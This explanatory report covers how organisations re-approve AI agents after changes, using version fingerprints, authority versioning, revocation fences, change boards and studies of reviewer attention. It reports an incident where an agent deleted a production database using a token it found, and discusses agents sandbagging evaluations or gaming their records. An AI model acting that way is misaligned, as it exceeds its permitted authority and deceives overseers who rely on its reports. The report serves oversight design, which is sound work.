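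The two companies disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane wrote that every Railway token can in effect do anything. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. When Crane wrote his post, he did not know that Railway would later recover the data. By both accounts, the token allowed far more than its purpose required, and the agent could access it.

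Surapani and colleagues distinguish between holding a valid token and having the authority to use it for a particular action. In those terms, the agent was able to delete the database but never had the authority to do so. Its written rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but Railway's system checked only the token.

The published triggers would probably not have caught this in advance. Neither company describes a recent change to the agent's model, prompt or tools. The important change was that somebody had saved a powerful token for an unrelated job in a place where the agent could read it. A team watching the agent's own permissions would not have seen that change.

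An agent's action-space therefore includes whatever it can do with any credential it can find. If someone left a token for the retailer's payment system in a folder the refund agent can read, the $50 cap might no longer hold, because the agent could bypass the refund function that enforces it. The approval should list the credentials within the agent's reach, and any new one found in a regular scan should trigger re-approval. The retailer could also leave a harmless decoy token in a file and give the agent a task it can't complete with its own access. If the agent uses the decoy, it isn't ready to be approved.

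Exposure can also depend on how a supplier's system handles mistakes. Before the incident, Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, but its programming interface carried them out at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the interface, which makes every customer's agent less dangerous without any change to the agents. Removing such a delay would increase customers' exposure, again without any change to their agents, so the loss of a supplier's safeguard should also reopen an approval.

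### Configuration against measured capability

Most published triggers depend on configuration, so a review begins when somebody changes the model or adds a tool. These triggers take little effort to apply, are hard to dispute, and can start a review before the change goes live. But they treat a trivial model update like a major one, and they miss the PocketOS token, a silent update, and customers who learn to talk the agent into paying.

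The alternative is to test the agent regularly and reopen the approval when the results change by more than a set amount. Some AI companies use thresholds like this for their models. Measured capability is closer to what the signer cares about, and testing can reveal a change that nobody announced.

A re-approval trigger based on evaluation scores has weaknesses. An overall score can hide a new loophole, as it did in the airline test. Results also vary from run to run, so a narrow threshold will produce false alarms. An agent that deliberately underperformed in evaluations, which the World Economic Forum lists as a warning sign, would defeat the trigger.

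Better results can also be a reason for review. Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by how little help it needs. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person helps a little, perhaps by approving its actions, and then helps more each round until it reaches that rate. Suppose the old refund agent needed a person for most disputed deliveries and the new one can handle them alone. Staff will soon want to stop checking those cases. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice that doesn't have to follow capability, so the retailer should decide openly how much autonomy to give the new agent, and the signer should approve that decision.

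The two kinds of trigger work best together. Any configuration change should start the tests, and for a new model or prompt, the retailer can usually use the results to decide whether the signer needs to review the agent again. The daily test orders can catch silent updates. But an increase in authority should go to the signer regardless of the results, because tests can't determine whether the retailer is willing to risk $160,000.

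### How low to set the threshold

Nobody seems to have good data on how much an AI agent must change before it should need re-approval. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in which 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. The questions they left for future research include what evidence justifies recertifying an agent, and how the duty of oversight changes when someone updates the agent or connects it to new tools.

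Rough numbers can still help set the threshold for re-approval. Suppose a review costs $400 in staff time, a careful signer catches half of the harmful changes, and a harmful change that gets through costs $16,000. The review pays for itself if the change has more than a 5% chance of being harmful, since 5% × 50% × $16,000 = $400. If the cap were $500, the possible loss would rise to $160,000 and the break-even chance would fall to 0.5%. The threshold should therefore be lower for an agent that can cause larger losses. It should also be lower for one that can do things nobody can undo, such as giving out a customer's address, than for one that only issues refunds, since a retailer can recover some of those made in error.

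Setting the threshold too low can be counterproductive. If the signer gets so many requests that they catch only one harmful change in ten, the break-even point at $16,000 rises from 5% to 25%, and most reviews are no longer worth their cost. AWS also warns that requiring a person's sign-off for every change slows the work and encourages teams to bypass the process. Even dangerous changes may then go in unreviewed.

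The retailer can adjust its threshold as it learns. Every few months, the signer could review 50 changes that went ahead without a signature. If five of them should have had one, the threshold is too high. If the signer approved the last 50 requests without asking any questions, either the threshold is too low or the signer has stopped reading them.

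## Tying the sign-off to the version that is running

A trigger achieves little if the agent keeps paying refunds while the request for re-approval waits in the signer's inbox. The retailer can prevent this by having the refund function check for a current approval before each payment. If the approval has expired or doesn't match the running agent, the function blocks the payment, so the agent can't keep paying refunds just because the signer hasn't responded.

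The check has to run outside the agent, in code and files that the agent can't alter. The approval also has to describe the agent precisely enough for software to compare that description with the version that is running.

### A specimen attestation

The names, versions and results below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signer | Ruth Hallam, risk owner, with Tom Birch as deputy |
| Signed | 1 December 2026, 10:00 |
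| Model | The supplier's version dated 14 October 2026, at the medium reasoning setting |
| Prompt | Version 23, fingerprint beginning 9c41e07b |
| Tools | Order lookup 2.3, fingerprint beginning 51d8a6f2, and refund function 5.1, fingerprint beginning e3070bc4 |
| Memory | On, tested with its contents of 30 November |
| Permitted actions | Read the order it is handling, refund up to $50 per order, and make up to 40 refunds an hour across all copies |
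| Risk accepted | Up to $16,000 in wrong refunds between checks |
| Evidence | The refund function rejected $50.01 and the 41st refund in an hour. The agent got 10 of 1,000 past requests wrong. The log reader found all 30 planted bad runs. A second page has the fraud team's objections and the replies |
| Assumptions | Someone reads the log every 8 hours. The agent can reach no credentials except those its two tools use. The returns policy of 1 September still applies |
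| Changes it survives | Prompt edits that loosen no limit and keep errors at or below 2% on the same 1,000 requests |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, 10:00 |
| Triggers | A new model, tool or credential, wider permissions, a missed log check, and the other events on the retailer's list |
| On lapse | The agent drafts refunds and a person sends them. Only the signer or the deputy can renew the approval |

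Hallam would sign under a sentence such as "I have read this evidence, and I accept this risk for this version until this date."

The entry for a lapse needs as much thought as the rest. If staff have to handle up to 960 refunds a day at three minutes each, a lapse can create 48 hours of daily work, and the signer will come under pressure to renew without reading anything. The retailer could let the agent keep issuing refunds of up to $10, which cuts the exposure to $3,200, and leave larger ones to staff. This fallback would suit an expired date or a late log check, but an agent that has leaked customers' addresses should stop completely. The signer should approve these fallbacks in the same document, since they are also ways of running the agent.

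### Pinning versions and fingerprinting files

Version pinning means naming the exact version of a component that the agent must use, instead of accepting whichever is newest. Programmers often do this with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package a program depends on. But a version number is a label that someone can attach to a different file.

A cryptographic fingerprint, also called a hash, comes from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. If someone changes "$50" to "$500" in the prompt, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The software that loads the prompt can recalculate the fingerprint each time and compare it with the one in the attestation.

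*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies this to tools. It proposes giving each agent a digital certificate that contains a fingerprint of the agent's complete tool configuration, with a human at the top of the chain of trust. If someone adds a tool, the configuration no longer matches the certificate.

Correcting a typo also changes a fingerprint. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that tying an approval to an agent's exact state catches every change but rejects many harmless ones. Tying it only to the list of tools misses a new prompt or an agent's move from testing software to releasing it. They propose that each approval list the kinds of change it permits, as the specimen does. After a permitted prompt edit passes its tests, the release software can record the new fingerprint under the existing signature. Any other mismatch suspends the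 approval.

### When the supplier runs the model

The retailer can fingerprint only the files it holds, and it doesn't hold the model's weights, so it has to rely on the supplier's version name. With some names, the model can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI warns developers that for one of its models, the "underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated".

Dated versions are a better choice, but Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, found that even these were not stable enough to tie a safety claim to. Over two months, they collected 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind an answer. None of the six model names they studied kept a stable enough configuration.

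Microsoft, which offers the same code to its own customers, describes it as a way to monitor changes in the "backend", so a new code doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has retrained the model. A change in hardware or serving software may make no difference to refunds. If the approval lapsed whenever the code changed, the agent might rarely run. The retailer should instead run its test orders when the code changes.

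Testing from outside can cost little. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is a small expense for a retailer with $16,000 at stake, though it would discourage a volunteer. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a cheaper test for whether a supplier is secretly sending some requests to a different model. It detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests costing a few cents, and met its standard for false alarms on all 26 unmodified services. But the tester has to score the answers locally, which probably limits the method to models that anyone can download.

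Ristea and Mavroudis also suggest that a supplier's own infrastructure could produce cryptographic proof of what it is running. That would be stronger evidence, but the retailer can't get it unless the supplier cooperates.

A pinned version is available only until the provider shuts it down. OpenAI, for example, announced that it would shut down gpt-5.1-codex on 23 July 2026. An attestation should expire early enough to leave time to test the replacement before the model is shut down.

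### How a change reaches the agent's authority

Fingerprints can't detect a change in the agent's surroundings. Mehdi Shajari, an independent researcher, proposes a way to handle both kinds of change in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, or ACCA. The agent's owner first sets a ceiling on its authority, and software then works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports. Suppose a trading agent has passed its tests in calm markets and may place orders of up to $10,000 on its own:

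1. **Change.** Prices begin to swing far more than they did during the tests.
2. **Evidence.** The software checks whether each test result is still valid and whether it still applies. The results are genuine and up to date, but they describe calm markets, so they no longer apply.
3. **Claims.** The claim that the agent can trade safely on its own loses its support.
4. **Authority.** The owner's policy sets out what the agent may do without that claim. It might allow the agent only to propose orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve.

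Shajari calls a change "authorization-relevant" if it could affect the evidence, a claim, a policy condition or permission for a particular action. A change is "authority-material" only if the agent's authority is different after the software has worked through the steps. Changing the colours on a dashboard is neither. A new model for the refund agent is authorization-relevant, because the old test results came from a different model. If the retailer has tested the new model and the results support the same $50 limit, the agent's authority stays the same. If nobody has tested it, the limit should fall until somebody does.

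The distinction could spare a signer many pointless requests. It also allows for a change that affects one action but not the agent's general authority. In one of Shajari's examples, an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but a particular $8,000 order also needs clearance from compliance staff. If they withdraw the clearance, the software should block that order without lowering the agent's limit.

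ACCA numbers each version of an agent's authority. In Shajari's illustration, the software approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number rises to 42. The checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the order because it still carries the number 41. Without this check, a program working through the queue could send an order that the agent no longer has authority to place. If the policy allows another attempt, the order must go through full approval again under version 42.

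Shajari tested a prototype built on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one scenario, the prototype cut the agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and stopped its live trading when the market became unfamiliar, then restored both when the market returned to normal. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy set the limit at $5,000 and allowed live trading to continue. In another scenario, the checkpoint rejected an order approved under version 1 because the agent's authority had moved to version 2, and the order never reached the broker.

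These results show that the mechanism works as designed in one trading setting. The experiments supplied the changes directly, so they can't show whether the system would detect a change by itself. If a supplier replaced a model silently, or nobody had recorded that a test depended on calm markets, the agent would keep its old authority. No real broker took part, and an outside broker could still accept an order just as the agent's authority changed. The tests also left out relevant changes that leave authority the same, the case that would spare signers the most work. Shajari designed the system and the tests, has patent applications pending on related ideas, and did not compare ACCA with a well-built alternative.

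### Who may widen an agent's authority

In the market test, the software restored the $10,000 limit without asking anyone. That seems acceptable because the owner had already set a $30,000 ceiling and a policy for changing the limit below it. Zhang and Zhang build their formal model on the same principle. Software can narrow an agent's authority at any time, but can widen it only on specified evidence and only up to the ceiling. Raising the ceiling takes a new grant from the user. They have not measured how often these rules would interrupt useful work.

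They also warn against relying on evidence that the agent can produce itself. A refund agent could build an excellent record by approving easy requests and passing the hard ones to staff. A firmer guarantee requires evidence from a source the agent can't influence, such as an independent test or a new human signature.

If a log check is late, the refund agent's cap could drop to $10, and the software could restore it to $50 once someone has read the log. The software can do this because the signer has already accepted the risk at $50 and reading the log resolves the problem. After a run of wrong refunds, a person should decide whether to restore the cap, because a few normal hours don't show what went wrong. Raising the cap to $60 still needs the signer's approval.

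Narrowing the agent's authority can also do harm. Customers wait longer for their money, and somebody might provoke a reduction on purpose, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. If a few hundred strange messages are enough to make the agent stop paying, an annoyed customer can stop refunds for everyone. The retailer could require a second sign of trouble before acting on an ambiguous signal, while still stopping the agent at once if a fingerprint doesn't match.

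Software can respond within moments, but only to conditions someone wrote down in advance. A person renewing an approval can ask whether those conditions still make sense, or whether the company still wants to risk $16,000.

### Certificates that other organisations can check

An insurer or a payment company can't use an attestation in the retailer's own files to find out whether the agent may still run. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate that these companies' software could read. It would give the deployment's permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date and a fingerprint of the evidence. The issuer could revoke it if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or a regulator changed the required standard. Everyone would learn of the revocation through a tamper-evident log.

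The proposal includes no tests, and its decision rule needs revision. The rule scores a deployment from 0 to 100 on five qualities and approves it if every score is high enough. One quality, "Risk", is defined as the expected probability and severity of harm, so taken literally, the rule would pass a more dangerous system more easily. Saparning presumably meant a higher score to indicate lower risk.

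A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer read the evidence. Revoking the certificate stops the agent only if something checks for revocation before the agent acts. The retailer has to decide what the refund function does when it can't reach the log of revoked certificates. Under ACCA, a checkpoint that can't confirm the agent's current authority within a set time blocks the action or requires a new authorization, which is the safer default.

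### An agent in mid-task

If the approval lapses while the agent is working, switching the agent off may not stop every action it has started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has already put a message in a queue. The controller gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's access token and sees the process end. Another program then picks up the message and carries out the action.

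Their solution adds a "fence" at the last system that can still block the action. In tests without real outside providers, that system accepted an already queued action when the controller had only cancelled the task, and also when the controller had withdrawn the authority but set no fence. With both the withdrawal and the fence in place, the system rejected the late action, even after a restart. The retailer's fence belongs where refunds are sent to the bank. It should block only refunds that depend on the lapsed approval, since staff may be sending their own refunds through the same system.

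Zhu and Wang also require the controller to report "indeterminate" if it can't prove that everything has stopped. A request that times out doesn't count as stopped. This caution is justified because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains, an action may have succeeded even though the confirmation never arrived. If the retailer assumes that an unconfirmed refund failed and sends it again, the customer may get the money twice, so a person should check with the bank first.

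A fence can't undo what the agent has already done, such as issuing a refund the bank has accepted or sending an address to a stranger. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, therefore calls for a record of what the agent completed before the revocation and what harm is still possible. It also calls for people to step in if the shutdown exceeds a preset time limit. For the refund agent, that limit could be a minute, after which staff would finish any half-done cases, such as a customer who has the refund but no confirmation.

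### Absence, emergencies and rollback

When a signer leaves, nobody who still works there has accepted the risk, even if the evidence about the agent is as good as before. The deputy should become responsible the same day and have perhaps ten working days to read the file and sign a new attestation. If the deputy doesn't sign, the approval lapses. Changing the name on the old document isn't enough, because the deputy may not accept a risk that the predecessor did. When the signer is on holiday, the deputy can decide on new requests under their own name. The deputy should take part in at least one renewal, so that they know the agent before they have to take over.

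In an emergency, anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent or lower its limits without a signature. Suppose, though, that the supplier's model fails on a Saturday and the only replacement is one the signer has never approved. The on-call owner could run the replacement for up to 24 hours with the $10 cap, provided the signer has agreed to that arrangement beforehand and the replacement passes the test orders. The software should end the permission automatically, because people tend to leave a temporary fix in place if it works. The signer should review what happened even if the retailer has already switched back to the original model.

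Rolling back to an approved version is often safe, and the old approval still counts if it hasn't expired, the fingerprints match and nobody withdrew that version because of a fault. But the rest of the system may have changed. The agent's memory may contain notes from the faulty version, the returns policy may be different, and the supplier may have retired the old model. The retailer should restore or clear the memory and run the test orders before the agent pays anyone. It should also avoid reviving old permissions for individual payments. In Shajari's market test, the restored authority became version 3, so an order approved under version 1 would still have needed a new decision.

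### Choosing an expiry date

An expiry date backs up the triggers because it takes effect even if every monitor fails. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) combines the two for much shorter permissions, which expire after a set time, a set number of conversation turns, a change of context or the completion of the approved action. A deployment approval can combine them over a longer period.

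The right sign-off period depends on how quickly the unmonitored assumptions can go wrong. For the refund agent, 90 days would mean about four renewals a year, or $1,600 if each review costs $400. Each renewal should include rerunning the 1,000 requests and rechecking the credentials the agent can reach, because December's results may no longer hold in March. The software should warn the signer two weeks before the sign-off expires. The retailer should keep expiry dates out of its busy season, when a lapse would do the most damage and the signer would have the least time to read.

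## Change advisory boards and the volume of approvals

Four renewals a year are easy to manage for one refund agent, but a company with 300 agents has a queue of approvals. IT departments have dealt with similar queues for decades. Many send proposed changes to a change advisory board, whose members come from areas such as operations, security and the business side.

### How a change board works

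To replace the refund function, the retailer's payments team files a request describing what will change, why, when, and how to undo it. Someone rates the risk. Mojaloop's *Change management*, a procedure for operators of an open-source payment system, requires a first approver to accept the request before the board sees it. The board, which often meets weekly, checks that the change doesn't clash with other work, then approves it, rejects it or asks for more information. After the release, someone records whether the change worked.

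Only "normal" changes go through all of this. "Standard" changes are routine, low-risk types that the board has approved in advance, much as the FDA can approve planned updates to medical devices before they are made. An "emergency" change gets a quick decision and a fuller review later. In the sample policy in Bank Wiki's *Change and release management*, an engineer phones or speaks to the chief technology officer or a delegate before making an emergency change. The automated tests still run, a review follows within 48 hours, and the board discusses the change at its next meeting.

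The three categories come from ITIL, guidance on running IT services that the British government began publishing in the late 1980s. Earlier editions made the board central to assessing changes, although formally it only advised the manager who decided. ITIL 4, published in 2019, lets an organisation choose a different "change authority" for each type of change, and accepts that fast-moving organisations often leave approval to colleagues of the person making the change.

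### What surveys say about boards

By then, research had cast doubt on whether boards helped. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) drew on almost 1,000 responses and sorted teams into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how many changes failed and how quickly they restored service after a failure. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval went with fewer failed changes. (One sentence in the report, read literally, links heavy approval to fewer failures, but the next paragraph contradicts it, so it is probably a slip.)

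Later surveys broadly agree. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability or failure rates, but a strong correlation between effective change management in general and better availability. The *2020 State of DevOps Report*, from Puppet and CircleCI, which both sell automation tools, associates effective change management with more automation and less manual approval.

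These findings don't show that boards make teams worse. DORA surveyed people at a single point in time, and it notes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, which could by itself produce the correlation. Two of the four measures are also about speed, so a board that meets fortnightly would lower a team's results even if all its decisions were correct. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal networks, and the lowest group was about 12% of them, or roughly 120 people.

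The finding about failures is also weaker than it sounds. Respondents picked their failure rate from six ranges, the lowest of which was 0–15%, so a board that cut failures from 14% to 2% would not have changed a respondent's answer.

The measure also counts a broken button and a leaked customer database as one failure each. Suppose one change in 1,000 would leak customers' addresses, and a board stops half of those. The overall failure rate would fall by 0.05 percentage points. No survey of this size could detect that, but customers might consider the protection worth a week's delay. Time to restore service has a similar problem, because a retailer can repair a refund page in an hour but can't undo a leak of addresses.

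The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, published a review in 2021 of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms had made in 2019. Changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents but 24% of the high-severity ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. These figures suggest that a firm that judged its approvals only by the number of incidents would underestimate how much changes contribute to serious ones.

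The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected nothing all year, according to the passage quoted by Johnston (2021) in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*. This doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since teams may fix or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. But major changes were still twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA's findings don't justify dropping oversight, since Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with longer-established governance had more successful changes.

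### Whether peer review and tests are enough for agents

DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, the group's current guidance, is still based on the 2019 results. It recommends that a colleague review each change, that automated tests look for problems before and after release, and that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. The board would help teams coordinate and would advise on business decisions, such as whether to launch sooner at a higher risk.

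Review by a colleague also stops people from approving their own work. Financial firms in the EU have to keep those duties separate under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, as Aquilina (2026), in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, explains. (The shared abbreviation is a coincidence.)

This is hard to apply to agents because it depends on tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that reliable test coverage costs more than most companies can afford. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on people, rather than automated tests, to evaluate the agent's work.

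A colleague's review may not catch defects that the tests miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They often felt highly confident but missed the defect, either because their checks were too general to reveal it or because they misread the evidence.

Small releases that are easy to undo probably carry over best, because they limit damage without anyone having to predict the failure. The retailer could start by giving a new prompt two of the 40 refunds an hour, which would cap wrongful payouts at $800 over 8 hours. AWS advises teams to test their rollback procedure every quarter so they don't discover during an incident that it is broken. Changes that could cause irreversible harm should still go to the signer.

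### Reviewing 300 agents

A company with 300 agents, each changing twice a month, has 7,200 changes a year. Reviewing every change for three hours would take 21,600 hours, or about 13 full-time reviewers at 1,660 working hours each. At ten minutes per change, the reviews would take 1,200 hours, which one full-time reviewer could cover.

Few companies will hire 13 people to do this. If a company hires one, that person will have about 14 minutes for each review, whatever the policy requires. A weekly board would have even less time. It would face about 138 of the year's 7,200 changes at each meeting, and a two-hour meeting would leave 52 seconds for each. Ordinary IT already has this problem. The firms in the FCA's review averaged 35,000 changes each in 2019, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*.

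The alternative is to route changes by risk, as AWS's three tiers, described earlier, do. Automated tests run first so that people never spend time on a change that fails the tests. The shares and times below are invented, but they show how much difference routing can make.

| Route | Share of changes | Changes a year | Time each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests only | 80% | 5,760 | None | 0 |
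| A colleague's review | 15% | 1,080 | 30 minutes | 540 |
| Full review and signature | 5% | 360 | 3 hours | 1,080 |
| Total | 100% | 7,200 | | 1,620 |

This takes about as much time as one full-time job, while still allowing three hours for each change that most needs a careful reading. If ten risk owners share the full reviews, each does three reviews a month.

It works only if the risky changes end up in the bottom row. The team proposing a change usually rates its risk, and would usually prefer the quick route. A post on ServiceNow's site suggests that low-risk changes could skip the board if they also have a high "change success score". A good record is useful evidence about routine work, but a team that has never had a failed release can still make a risky change, such as raising the refund cap to $500. It would be safer for software to send any change to a limit, tool, permission or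 credential straight to full review, whoever proposes it.

The spot check of unsigned changes suggested for the retailer would also have to grow. Checking a random 5% of the 5,760 changes that only software had tested, at half an hour each, would take 144 hours a year. If 1% of the 5,760 were harmful, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

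When a reviewer doesn't respond in time, AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and sending higher-risk ones to a backup approver. Automatic approval should never apply to a change that needs a signature, because the change could then go ahead without the signer reviewing it.

### How carefully people read what they approve

The best recent measurements come from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These permissions are action approvals, which are quicker and far more frequent than deployment approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%.

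Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% did so early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

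Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that automated check the default in a product it sells. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Some of the late decline could be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command chosen to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

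Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read a plan more carefully because it comes up less often and affects more of the work, which would be encouraging for deployment approvals. But they may reject a safe plan because they want something built differently.

What reviewers see affects what they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

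| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The further gain from linking those facts could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half of the requests were unsafe. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers there have less reason to stay alert.

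A clearer display can also mislead reviewers. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new design helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

People say they review more carefully than the tests show. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied, and in 80 of those the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

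Writing rules in advance may only postpone the decision about whether to approve an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approving each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Their rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. A signer who writes "refer unusual refunds to a person" could run into the same problem.

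Renewing an agent's approval is probably more like the periodic reviews where managers confirm that staff still need access to company systems. A manager with a long list of names can easily approve them all, since removing someone's access may soon cause a complaint. Comparable measurements of how carefully managers review these lists are hard to find.

A signer with three hours to review one file is in a much better position than a developer facing a fiftieth prompt, so we can't assume that signers miss 86% of dangerous changes. But a reviewer who has to get through 138 changes a week at ten minutes each is in a position closer to the developer's.

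### Checking the reviewers

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, making the risk clear, and requiring a written reason for decisions on high-risk actions. It also recommends tracking override rates and response times, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. The World Economic Forum reserves checkpoints for events with significant consequences, such as legal or financial ones, which should at least limit the number of approvals.

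These suggestions are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether tracking such figures makes people better at reviewing agents. The figures are also easy to misread. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer has the same rejection rate as someone who rejects 1% at random. Response times are only a rough guide too. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw linked evidence were faster than those who read the log, but approved no more unsafe requests. Still, if a signer takes 40 seconds to approve a file that takes three hours to read, the company can tell that the signer didn't review it properly.

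Planting test cases measures the reviewer's work more directly. Anthropic's experiment did this on a large scale and exposed a problem that the 97% approval rate could only suggest. The experiment doesn't show whether regular planted cases would keep people alert.

The company with 300 agents could give each of its ten signers one planted change a quarter, such as an hourly limit that turns out to apply to each copy of the agent separately. That makes 40 a year and takes about 120 hours. If the signers catch 20, their true catch rate is probably between a third and two-thirds, which would be a fair check on the earlier assumption that a careful signer catches half of harmful changes. Four planted changes per signer are too few to judge any one signer reliably. The release software must block a planted change even if somebody approves it.

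Rotating reviewers is another possible remedy. The decline over long sessions in Anthropic's test supports this, at least for repetitive work such as reading the refund log. Rotation suits signers less well because a new signer knows less about the agent and is easier to persuade.

If the signers miss most of the planted changes, the company should look at the size of the queue before blaming them, because a replacement signer with the same 138 changes a week would probably miss them too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires after a certain number of requests, and found that sending that reviewer every request let more dangerous actions through than sending a selection. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, but Anthropic's testers give some reason to believe that assumption.

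## How frontier AI companies approve models and reopen approvals

Before the retailer's signer can approve a refund agent, somebody at the supplier has to approve the model inside it. Three frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, publish their rules for approving models. The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's work.

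Frontier AI companies' frameworks all deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. That sum is 62,500 times what the refund agent could lose between checks, so a supplier could follow its own rules without considering refunds. But these companies have had to decide who approves a system that keeps changing, and their answers differ a good deal.

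| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, whose report other staff criticise | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | "Leadership" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | A board committee, which can halt a release | The board and a trust, whose approval is necessary in one kind of case | Nobody specified |
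| Who the rules name | Groups, job titles and two legal entities | Two offices | No person or office |
| What reopens the decision | A material change in capability or use, or a serious incident, plus a check every six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model, plus a new report every three to six months | A gain in capability that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk |

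### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, can recommend approving a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership then decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that the committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice. Those requests make the committee's power more reassuring than if it had never been used, though a delay alone doesn't make a model safer.

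"Leadership" could mean one executive or ten. In the section of its governance framework on who is responsible for managing risk, OpenAI assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees the risks there. A company can pay a fine, but only a person can be questioned about why the company accepted a risk.

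Job titles can also go out of date. The framework, published in May 2026, lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. An outsider relying on the May document would have struggled to tell who was now responsible for what.

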